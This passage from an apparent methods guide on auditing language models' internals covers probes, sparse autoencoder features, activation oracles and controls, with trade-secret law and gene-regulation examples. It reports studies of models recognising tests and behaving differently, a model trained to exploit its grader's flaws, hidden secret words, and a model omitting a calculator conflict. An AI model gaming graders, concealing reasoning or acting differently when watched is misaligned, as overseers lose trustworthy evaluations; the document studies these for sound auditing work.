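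Checking with other models is no substitute for expert review. When Gull and colleagues had three language models screen their problem templates, 147 of 150 passed, but a majority of the human experts rejected 15 of those. An audit of reasoning most needs its checkers to catch misstated rules. In a separate test, the researchers planted 60 misstated rules or formulas in sound solutions without changing any numbers, and none of the four language models they tried recognised more than about a third of them as errors.

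Two measures discouraged the human experts from simply approving the templates. They solved one example of each template by hand before they could see the official solution, and they knew that some templates contained planted errors. Each expert rejected all four planted errors in their field. An auditor can easily adopt both measures, which also help against anchoring.

Machine-written cases can also be too easy. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports that some models did better on contrast sets written by GPT-4o than on the original test, possibly because the edits were too obvious. The model that writes the cases can also add clues. When Devbunova had a model turn chat requests into test questions, some of the questions already had the answer filled in. These leaked answers partly hid the effect of format, and removing them raised the probe's error rate on multiple-choice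 versions from 55–70% to 94–95%.

### Leakage and models that recognise a test

A model that was trained on a scenario may reproduce a memorized answer instead of reasoning through the case. Bean and colleagues advise keeping some items unpublished and testing for leakage. They also suggest adding a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers filter the file out of their training data. Even unpublished scenarios need checking if a model wrote them, because it may have reproduced a textbook case that the audited model was also trained on.

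Another defence is to generate fresh cases. Each template in *ENGTRACE* is a short program that picks new numbers, writes a problem and calculates every intermediate result. Gull and colleagues tried rewording problems, and no model's accuracy changed significantly. They note that this rules out only memorised wording, since the numbers and structure stayed the same. In the database example, the auditor could start from private code that has never been online and change what the code does as well as the names in it.

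Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Twenty-four models beat chance. The best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the models could no longer rely on format, some of the better ones fell to chance. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so these figures may understate what the strongest models can do.

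A model's recognition of a test can affect results even when it is imperfect. One model refused 16.5% of requests outright when the prompt described the situation as real and 10.7% when it described it as hypothetical. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts until models could no longer report whether they were in a test, yet probes could still distinguish the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly from the models' activations.

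The best protection against a model suspecting a test is to make scenarios look like real work. A code-review scenario should arrive as an ordinary change request, with a description and surrounding files, and should not ask "Is this code vulnerable?" Every version should have the same format, so that the model has equal reason to suspect a test in each. A variable name such as `unsafe_input` can still upset this balance, because it looks like something from a security exercise and might make the model suspicious of the whole task. Taking the alarming names from real projects would reduce that risk.

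## Reading the model's internals and ruling out false positives

The auditor runs the scenarios through the model and records its activations. The right measurement depends on what the auditor wants to claim.

| Measurement | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information about the cue | Whether the model uses it |
| SAE features | One or a few directions carry that information | Whether the model uses them, and whether their labels are right |
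| Description in words | A hypothesis about what the activations contain | Whether the description is true |
| Intervention | The answer depends on the activations the auditor changed | Whether the change affected only the cue |

In the database example, a probe could show that the model registers whether a visitor's text reaches the query, but only an intervention could show that the model rejects the program for that reason. Probes take little effort, so it makes sense to start with them and save interventions for the most promising cues.

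### A direction and a score

The simplest probe requires only averages. The auditor picks a layer and a position, such as the last word of the program, and averages the activations there over the unsafe programs and over the safe ones. Subtracting one average from the other gives a difference-of-means direction:

*d* = average for unsafe programs − average for safe programs

To score a new program with activations *h*, the auditor measures how far it lies along this direction from *c*, the midpoint between the two averages:

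score = (*h* − *c*) · *d* / |*d*|

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |*d*| is the length of *d*. A positive score puts the program on the unsafe side.

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the unsafe programs average (4, 3) and the safe ones average (1, −1), then *d* is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new program at (4, 2) scores (1.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.7. The average unsafe program scores 2.5, so the new one is well on the unsafe side.

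Researchers often summarise such scores with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe program scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The auditor should calculate the AUC only on programs that did not contribute to the averages.

### Estimating what the answer depends on

To learn which neurons (single units of the network) affect an answer, an auditor could switch them off one at a time, but a large model has too many. The gradient offers a shortcut. It is the rate at which an output *F*, such as the model's leaning towards "unsafe", changes as a neuron's activation *a* increases slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every neuron at once. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the neuron contributes:

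importance ≈ *a* × ∂*F*/∂*a*

If the activation is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, switching the neuron off should lower the output by about 0.6. With a contrastive pair, the auditor can instead estimate what would happen if the neuron took the value *a*′ that it has in the other version:

change in *F* ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*F*/∂*a*

Both formulas assume the gradient stays constant throughout the change, which may not hold for large changes. The auditor should therefore run the actual intervention on the neurons that rank highest.

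The same estimate works for SAE features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested it on four combinations of model and SAE. Among features that had some effect when switched off, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases. Predictions based on a probe were right in only 17–35%, below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably in part because a probe that reads only the last position predicts no change when a feature is active only at earlier ones.

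In one of the researchers' examples, Google's Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so the overall percentages are better evidence.

Guo and colleagues prove that records of activations and answers generally cannot determine what an intervention will do, even with better statistics. A set of scenarios varies the activations in only some directions, and an intervention usually pushes them in others. The rest of the network could respond to that push in any way and still give the same answers on every scenario. The groups of prompts they tested contained at most eleven each, and nearly all of a typical push lay outside the directions in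 which the activations had varied. A set of scenarios written by experts may well be just as small.

### Controls

Each of these controls tests a different innocent explanation for a positive result:

| Control | What the auditor does | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | Trains a classifier on word counts, without any activations | The probe may only be detecting wording |
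| Unseen wording | Tests on scenarios that a different person or model wrote | The probe has learned stock phrases |
| Random labels | Shuffles the labels and repeats the whole analysis | The method finds a pattern where there is none |
| Random features | Repeats the test with features picked at random | Almost any features would have worked |
| Layer chosen on separate data | Picks the layer on one set of scenarios and reports results on another | The best layer was merely the luckiest |
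| Random interventions of equal size | Pushes the activations equally far in random directions | Any disturbance would have changed the answer |

The first control can change how we interpret a strong result. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) trained probes to detect 26 fact patterns that matter in trade-secret cases, such as whether a company had taken security measures. The test passages were short and machine-written. The probes were almost perfect for every pattern in all three models, with AUCs of at least 0.998, but so was a classifier that saw only words and pairs of adjacent words. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their probes show the information can be read from the models but don't separate it from the wording that expresses it.

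A crossed design makes it harder for the word-count classifier to tell the safe and unsafe versions apart, because they contain nearly the same words. The classifier might still succeed if, for example, the name of the visitor's text always follows the same word in the unsafe versions, so the auditor should run it to check.

Machine-written scenarios also tend to reuse phrases. Two of the sample passages about missing security measures describe a company that "kept the specifications on a shared drive with no access controls". A probe can do well on new passages from the same source by recognising such phrases. Zhang and Ashley suggest adding passages that change the legal facts rather than the wording, for instance by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

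A probe with thousands of inputs can separate almost any ten scenarios perfectly, whatever their labels, so the auditor should also train one on shuffled labels and check that its AUC on new scenarios drops to about 0.5. When several scenarios share a source, the auditor should shuffle the labels by source. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, then used probes to identify each copy's word from its activations. The paper notes that the same copies supplied both training and test examples, so the probes may have identified the copy rather than the word. A probe that did this would still score well if each copy were assigned a random label shared by all its examples.

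Zhang and Ashley also ran the random-feature control. Five randomly chosen SAE features had an average AUC of 0.53 to 0.58, compared with about 0.95 for a single selected feature. The selected features therefore carry more information than arbitrary ones, though this too could be information about wording. For each fact pattern, Zhang and Ashley reported whichever of three layers did best on the test passages, which biases the results upward. The bias is probably small, since there were almost 4,000 test passages and the best layer typically led the next by only 0.011, but with ten scenarios a layer could easily do best by luck.

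Interventions need a control because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward and then asked it for an odd one. It nearly always gave an even number. Pushing its activations from "even is rewarded" towards "even is penalized" produced odd numbers more often than a random push did, and every answer was still a number, so the model had not broken down. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

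### Why ten scenarios are too few for a search

Suppose an SAE has 65,536 features, like one in the legal study, and none of them is related to the cue. The auditor runs five unsafe and five safe scenarios and, for each feature, ranks the ten by how strongly they activate it. The five unsafe scenarios can occupy the ten places in 252 ways, all equally likely. Two of these separate the groups perfectly, with the unsafe scenarios either all at the top or all at the bottom. Both count, because the auditor doesn't know in advance whether a feature that tracks the cue will be more active in the unsafe scenarios or the safe ones. On average, 65,536 × 2 / 252, or about 520, features will therefore separate the groups perfectly by chance.

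| Scenarios of each kind | Possible arrangements | Perfect features expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 520 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 38 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 2,704,156 | 0.05 |

The probability that at least one feature separates the two kinds perfectly by chance is still about 50% with ten examples of each, but falls to about 5% with twelve.

The calculation assumes that the features are independent and that no two scenarios tie. In practice, many SAE features stay at zero on all the scenarios and cannot separate them, which lowers the number of features that pass by chance. Searching three layers instead of one triples that number, and accepting nearly perfect features raises it further. Relaxing the standard for contrastive pairs also raises it. If a feature only has to be consistently higher, or consistently lower, in the unsafe version of each pair, then ten pairs leave 65,536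 × 2 / 2¹⁰ = 128 features by chance, and it takes 17 pairs to reduce that to one.

Expert time is too scarce to spend on a search like this. The same ten scenarios are far more useful for testing a feature the auditor has already chosen. If the auditor has also predicted which way the feature will point, a meaningless one has only a 1 in 252 chance of correctly separating the two groups of five. Even with five candidate features, the chance that any of them passes by luck is about 2%. It is better to search with a large set of machine-written scenarios, after experts have checked a sample, and save the expert-written ones for testing a few candidates. The expert-written scenarios also serve as the test on unseen wording.

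Statistical methods can limit false discoveries in a large search. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for features that help tell positive film reviews from negative ones. He kept the 512 most active of a small language model's 32,768 features and generated a fake version of each, called a knockoff, with the same pattern of correlations but no connection to the reviews' labels. A feature passed only if it was sufficiently more useful than its knockoff. The method selected 129 features, and the target was for at most 10% of them to be false.

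An auditor should be careful about borrowing this approach. It used 4,096 labelled sentences, far more than experts could write. It also assumes that activations follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit for features that are usually zero. Keeping only the most active features could discard a rare cue before the test begins. Enkhbayar also describes the features that did not pass as noise or spurious correlations, but failing the test does not show that they are.

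More scenarios protect against chance but not against confounds, such as alarming names that always accompany unsafe code.

### The limits of SAE features

An SAE approximates an activation *h* by adding up directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each multiplied by the strength *z* of its feature:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant. The basic design learns the directions by minimising the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the feature strengths that keeps most of them at zero (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Neither the error nor the penalty requires a feature to match a concept that an expert would recognise.

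The label a person or language model gives a feature can be partly wrong. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, checked machine-written labels for 17 features of Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. A typical label names a type of amino acid and the context in which the feature responds to it, such as a site that binds zinc. The amino acid was right every time, but the context was right in only 11 of the 16 cases they could test. The features had first passed a screening in which a language model had to pick the odd one out of five protein fragments. A simple rule based only on the types of amino acid did slightly better than the language model, so passing was weak evidence that a feature tracked anything more complex than amino acid type.

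Features also miss cases that they seem to cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer. People who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples, so poor texts don't explain the failures. The researchers had already excluded about four-fifths of the features they sampled, mostly because they were too rare or needed a longer text, so the rate across all of this SAE's features could be quite different. Features in SAEs with more features responded less reliably on average.

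One cause of such gaps is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a feature for words that start with S misses three words out of ten because other features cover them. A feature for "untrusted data" might fail to activate on uploaded files if the SAE has a separate feature for uploads. An auditor who relied on the general feature would then wrongly conclude that the model had overlooked the danger.

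In feature splitting, the general feature may not exist. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a single feature for punctuation can split into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, although the model may rely on the broader category. Switching off one of these narrower features may then have little effect on the answer, even if the model depends heavily on the concept.

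SAEs may miss rare concepts altogether. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common. An SAE is therefore likely to miss cues about unusual cases, and experts' most valuable cues are often of this kind.

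Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding key parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). So good benchmark scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. A feature can still be useful in an audit, but the auditor has to test that feature on scenarios and with interventions.

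### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by further training a copy of the model under study. The auditor's prompt contains a question and placeholder symbols. The program rescales the recorded activations to match the copy's own activations at those symbols, then adds them together. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some ask about the instructions the model was following, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others ask for the words just before or after those whose activations were recorded.

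An auditor could then ask "Does untrusted text reach the query?" But the question may suggest the answer, much as a leading question can in an interview with an expert. Natural-language autoencoders avoid this because they take no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a model together. The first sees an activation *h* and writes a short description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error between the original and the rebuilt version *ĥ*:

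error = |*h* − *ĥ*|²

The rebuilt activations capture 60–80% of the variation, but the descriptions can still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does, just as a nickname can identify someone without describing them accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a similar tool by Chalnev. The tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

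Some errors are easy to see, as when the tool wrongly described a passage about Korean history as mentioning a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring positions. With an oracle, the auditor can ask the same question repeatedly. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked ten times for a model's secret word and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten responses agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items met that threshold.

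In a subtler error called text inversion, the tool reconstructs the input text from the activations and then reasons about it independently. The resulting answer can be correct but useless to the audit. In the database example, an oracle could recover the code, identify the danger and report it, even though the audited model had never detected it. Comparing cases with identical text can rule this out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one tool to three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The tool's descriptions differed even though the prompt was the same, so it must have picked up something besides the text.

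The system in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first writes out the text it recovers from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions about that text. An auditor can compare the recovered text with the original input to catch invented details. However, the answers still describe what the activation retains about the input, which may differ from what the audited model concluded.

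These tools are most useful for suggesting hypotheses that the auditor can then test another way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the calculator. A separate method based on gradients and SAE features supported this by showing that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the calculator's.

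### When the auditor finds nothing

All the controls above guard against false positives, but an auditor can also miss a concept that is present by looking in the wrong place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned this idea, while descriptions from two-thirds of the way through did not. A model may also store a concept in a form that a simple probe cannot detect, or divide it among SAE features too weak to notice individually.

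An oracle used to read a model's internals can have a blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva expected that an oracle trained on a model with a secret word would be especially good at detecting that word, but in the clearest case it was much worse. An oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on the same model it was examining. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to report it.

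The choice of score can also hide a result. Bauer and colleagues tested whether an oracle could tell when a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear). It was right only half the time, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it leaned towards "Yes" more strongly in the sycophantic cases, so its AUC, which measures how well it ranked those cases above the others, was 0.83.

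A failed intervention is equally hard to interpret, because the model may have another route to the same answer. The auditor could switch off several related features together, or copy all the activations at a layer from the other version of a contrastive pair.

Before reporting that a cue is absent, the auditor should check that the method can find something comparable in the same model, with the same number of scenarios. If the cue is the path from the search box to the query, a fair comparison might be another fact about how data move through the program, one the model has been shown to use when answering a simpler question. If the method misses that fact too, its failure to find the cue is very little evidence that the model lacks it.

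## Testing legal reasoning against the facts that decide a case

Decades ago, researchers recorded the cues lawyers use in one kind of dispute, so an auditor of legal reasoning can start from that list instead of conducting new interviews.

### How HYPO and CATO recorded lawyers' knowledge

A trade secret is valuable information that a company keeps to itself, such as a recipe or a manufacturing method. When a company sues a competitor for taking one, lawyers on both sides compare the dispute with decided cases. HYPO, a program Kevin Ashley described in a 1991 book, made such comparisons using the kinds of facts that had mattered to courts. Vincent Aleven's CATO (1997), built to teach students to argue from cases, organised these facts into 26 factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that gives a court a reason to decide for one side. Thirteen favour the plaintiff (the company that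 sues) and thirteen favour the defendant.

Bench-Capon explains in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) that the list largely follows the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The absence of a factor is generally not a reason to decide for the other side. Security is the only subject with a factor for each side. F6 applies if the plaintiff took enough security measures to help its case, F19 applies if it took none, and neither applies if it took some but too few. An auditor who labelled every passage without F6 as an example of F19 would therefore mislabel some of them.

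CATO also groups the factors by the legal issue they affect. For the plaintiff to win, the information must have been a trade secret and the defendant must have misappropriated it. Two factors concern reverse engineering, which means working out how a product is made by examining it, but they belong to different issues. F16 applies if someone could learn the information this way, which makes it less likely to count as a trade secret. F25 applies if the defendant did learn it this way, which suggests there was no misappropriation.

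The difference between a recipe that could easily be duplicated and one that the defendant worked out by analysing the product can affect the outcome of a case. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), the defendants argued that the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade was not a secret because others could easily duplicate it. The court weighed this argument against the other evidence, and Mason won. The distillery would have had a separate defence if it had worked out the recipe by analysing the drink.

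Recognising factors is only the start of a legal argument. Suppose a plaintiff relies on an earlier case in which the defendant used deception, but the new defendant bribed an employee. The defendant can point out the difference, and the plaintiff can reply that both are improper means. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on such arguments, giving them ready-made lists of factors. The models were good at listing the differences between two cases, but when they had to find every difference that the other side could not explain away, they gave exactly the right list only 11–34% of the time. This shows that a model can reason badly even when it is given all the factors. The models tested were from 2025, including GPT-5, so current ones may do much better.

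### Finding the factors in a model's activations

Zhang and Ashley tested whether the 26 factors can be read from the activations of three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. Real cases mix many factors, so they had a language model write passages of two to four sentences, each about one factor. A second model labelled the passages using CATO's definitions, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one. In a blind check of 220 passages, human judgments matched the models' labels on 217.

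The researchers averaged each passage's activations and trained a probe for each factor. These probes were almost perfect, but so was the word-count classifier. Single SAE features scored from 0.86 to 1.00 at the best of three layers, which the researchers chose using the test passages. The hardest factor was the use of restricted materials (F14), but combining five features raised its score to about 0.97.

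The blind check supports the labels but cannot show what the probes detected. The models did not answer any legal questions, and the researchers did not intervene on the models. The study therefore shows that the activations distinguish these passages, but not that a model would use any factor to decide a case.

The scores for reverse engineering show how little a high AUC can mean. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same SAE feature was the best single feature for both F16 and F25, scoring 0.958 and 0.951. Those scores are compatible with a feature that cannot tell the two factors apart. The test set has about 135 passages per factor, so the F25 passages were competing with roughly 3,800 others, of which only about 3.5% concerned F16. A feature that recognised any mention of reverse engineering, but guessed between F16 and F25, would score

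0.965 × 1 + 0.035 × 0.5 ≈ 0.98

This is higher than the real feature's score. The full probe for F25 scored at least 0.998, so it must usually have separated the two. But it could have done so by using the difference between "could" and "did", which a word-count classifier can also detect.

In each of the two larger models, the best feature for F16 was different from the best feature for F25. Each feature could still respond to both factors, so this does not show that either one tracks the legal distinction. An auditor would have to compare F16 passages directly with F25 passages, without including thousands of easier examples.

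### Pairs that would show what the model has learned

The most useful test passages would use nearly the same words while changing which factor applies. These invented pairs show how:

| First passage | Second passage | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Orlin's chemists worked out Marlow's syrup formula by analysing a bottle. Pell's chemists never tried. Marlow sues Orlin. | Pell's chemists worked out Marlow's syrup formula by analysing a bottle. Orlin's chemists never tried. Marlow sues Orlin. | F25 applies only to the first; F16 applies to both |
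| A buyer who opens the pump can see how the valve works but not who made it. | A buyer who opens the pump can see who made the valve but not how it works. | F16 applies only to the first |
| Marlow locks its laboratory to stop visitors seeing the formula. | Marlow locks its laboratory to stop visitors breathing the fumes. | F6 applies only to the first |

In the first pair, a feature that detects talk of reverse engineering should respond equally to both passages, while a feature for F25 should respond only when the defendant did the analysis. The auditor should vary the names across many pairs so that "Orlin's chemists worked" is not itself a clue. The third pair includes access restrictions that have no legal significance, as Zhang and Ashley suggest.

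A lawyer should check even pairs as simple as these. In the second syrup passage, a company other than the defendant knows the formula. If Pell competes with Marlow, another factor might apply, that competitors know the information (F20). The auditor could add to both passages a third competitor that knows the formula, so that F20 applies in both.

The auditor would test whether the model uses the distinction by asking it first whether Marlow had a trade secret in the syrup case, and then whether Orlin misappropriated it. Replacing the activations that carry F25 with those from the other passage should affect the second answer much more than the first. If both answers shift equally towards the defendant, the intervention has probably changed the model's general leaning rather than its representation of this one fact.

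Wang and colleagues came closest to such a test with their intervention on Chinese criminal cases. The direction that made Qwen3-8B less likely to convict had its clearest effect around layer 22. Reversing it generally made the model more likely to convict, and random directions had smaller effects.

Their study also shows that a model can learn to pass contrastive pairs without learning the law. After training on the pairs, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B scored about 99% on new ones. The researchers then tested them on cases from two other collections. When a case lacked a decisive fact or contained only an accusation, the trained models wrongly found the charge established 94–97% of the time. Qwen3-8B had made this mistake less often before training. Pairs written by a second author are therefore especially important if the developer may have trained on the first set.

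Another approach is to keep the facts and change the law. *Which Changes Matter?*, a 2026 study of Chinese criminal law, uses both edits that should change a legal prediction and edits that should not. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, researchers asked models about a different article of the European Convention. On one pair of articles, the models changed their verdict in 31–59% of cases, compared with 14–23% when only the wording of the question changed, so they were responding to more than wording.

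When the same study replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", the models' choice of legal holding changed at most 22% of the time. This is weak evidence of bad reasoning, because a lawyer might well choose the same holding from the unchanged surrounding text.

### Switching off neurons that matter for legal tests

In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that models need to answer legal questions. They used exam-style tests of Chinese, American and Swiss law, along with tests of medicine, arithmetic, physical common sense and translation. For each of seven models, they used each neuron's activation and gradient to estimate its importance to each test. They then set the top 0.5% (between 1,305 and 9,338 neurons) to zero and measured accuracy on new questions.

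Legal accuracy fell close to zero almost everywhere. The researchers compared this with switching off the same number of random neurons, and state that the random version left performance almost identical to the baseline. Their own results often differ from this description:

| Model and legal test | Normal accuracy | Important neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese law | 64.5% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
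| Qwen3-8B, Swiss law | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swiss law | 39.8% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swiss law | 35.0% | 0.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, American law | 20.0% | 15.0% | 46.6% |

Suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by more than ten percentage points in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and legal test, and raised it in ten of those 12. The paper does not explain these changes. Suppressing thousands of random neurons is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of law, so the scores without suppression probably understate some models' knowledge. For example, a model may have picked the right option but written it in a form that the scoring program did not recognise.

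The scores after suppression point to a similar problem. Each question in the American test has five options, so guessing would score about 20%. With the important neurons suppressed, every model scored 15% or less, and most scored below 5%. A model that had lost only its legal knowledge should still score near 20%, so the suppression may have stopped the models from giving usable answers.

Suppressing "legal" neurons often damaged other abilities too. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, switching off the neurons important for one test reduced scores on nearly every test to close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B behaved similarly for most tests. In the other three models, the damage stayed mostly within the test used to select the neurons. When Onami and colleagues left on the neurons that ranked highly for all seven tests, the damage became specific to the selected test in every model. In Qwen3-8B,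 they spared only 316 of 5,529 neurons.

The three legal tests also shared a relatively large number of important neurons, which the researchers take as a sign that some legal components span jurisdictions. The overlap could also come from the tests' shared multiple-choice format. In four models, the legal neurons overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense, which were also tested with multiple-choice questions. GPT-OSS-20B fits this explanation less well, because its legal neurons also overlapped with those for arithmetic.

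An auditor could avoid much of this uncertainty by ranking neurons by how they affect the difference between two matched cases. In the syrup example, both passages have the same format and almost the same words, so neurons needed only to produce an answer should matter equally to both. Suppressing neurons that carry F25 should make the model's answers to the two cases more alike, and the model should still be able to answer other questions.

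### When lawyers disagree about the right reasoning

The tests so far rely on lawyers agreeing about what each fact means. The blind check of 220 suggests that they often do on simple passages, but they disagree on harder cases. According to an appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper, two criminal-law students independently reviewed each of 12,564 candidate pairs. They disagreed on 12% of the pairs, and a law professor decided whether to keep those.

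Rules also vary by jurisdiction. In some of the Chinese pairs, the edit makes the defendant too young to be criminally responsible. The age limit depends on the country and, in Chinese law, on the charge, so the same edit might change the verdict in one court but not in another. Each scenario needs to state which law applies, or a model may be marked wrong for correctly applying a different one.

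Judges on the same court can reason differently from the same law. A textualist looks mainly at a statute's wording, while a purposivist gives more weight to what it was meant to achieve. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines such differences in 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with a majority opinion and a dissent that gave opposite answers to the same question. Three law-trained annotators labelled all 220 opinions on fourteen dimensions, such as textualism versus purposivism. Any two annotators agreed 69% of the time on average, but only 51% of the time on whether an opinion favoured formal or substantive equality. The researchers chose cases with a dissent, so judges would probably disagree less in ordinary cases.

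An auditor who expected every model to reason like a textualist would penalise reasoning that some Supreme Court justices use. It is fairer to specify a method and test whether the model can follow it. Zheng and colleagues gave models a profile of a justice's views, without the name, and asked how that justice would decide. Accuracy averaged 62% with the profile, and the test was designed so that it would be 50% without one. Without a profile, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, which the researchers attribute mostly to recall. This makes well-known cases a poor test of legal reasoning.

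Agreement with a court is also an unreliable measure of legal reasoning. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. It was right in 77–82% of 22 cases, depending on the prompt, but always answering "violation" would have scored 77%. Three senior law students rated how fully the model's reasoning covered the steps in the court's reasoning. Their ratings barely correlated with whether the prediction was right (*r* = 0.08). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the model made only four or five wrong predictions with each prompt and most ratings were high.

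In one case, a Turkish prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large quantities of them for hidden messages, and found the restriction proportionate. The model went through the standard legal steps but overlooked this practical problem, which the researchers describe as tacit knowledge. A list of cues taken from the legal test would probably have omitted it too.

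Language models are not yet a good substitute for lawyers in judging legal reasoning. Three models graded answers that the students had also graded. The models' scores agreed with one another more than the students' did, but correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Agreement among the models therefore doesn't show that they can judge legal reasoning.

Auditors can deal with some of this disagreement by asking separately whether a fact is present, which issue it bears on and how much weight it deserves. Lawyers working under the same rules should usually agree on the first two but are more likely to disagree about the weight. In *Mason*, a model could properly treat the ease of copying the recipe as a point against Mason and still decide for him, but it would be an error to ignore that fact.

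An auditor can test what influences a model even on legal questions that have no agreed answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) chose 15 questions on which appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland had split. They argue that a judge should be open to persuasion but should not decide a case on the skill of the advocates. An auditor could give the model plain and eloquent versions of the same legal points. The model should reach the same decision with both versions, whichever side it favours.

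## Testing biological models for mechanism rather than association

Biologists can often settle whether something matters with an experiment, whereas lawyers can disagree indefinitely about whether a fact should matter. Biologists need experiments because genes that are active together do not necessarily influence each other. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and turn other genes up or down. A transcription factor and the genes it regulates are often active in the same cells, but so are many unrelated genes. For example, MKI67 and TOP2A are both active in dividing cells, but this does not mean that one switches on the other.

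To find out whether one gene affects another, biologists turn down the first and see which others change. This does not tell them whether the effect is direct or indirect. Suppose gene A raises gene B and B raises gene C, each passing on half of any change. If A falls by 1, B falls by 0.5 and C by 0.25, although A acts directly only on B. An AI model might therefore have learned which genes are active together, which genes change when another does, or which genes act directly on others. An auditor needs different evidence for each.

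### Databases as stored expert knowledge

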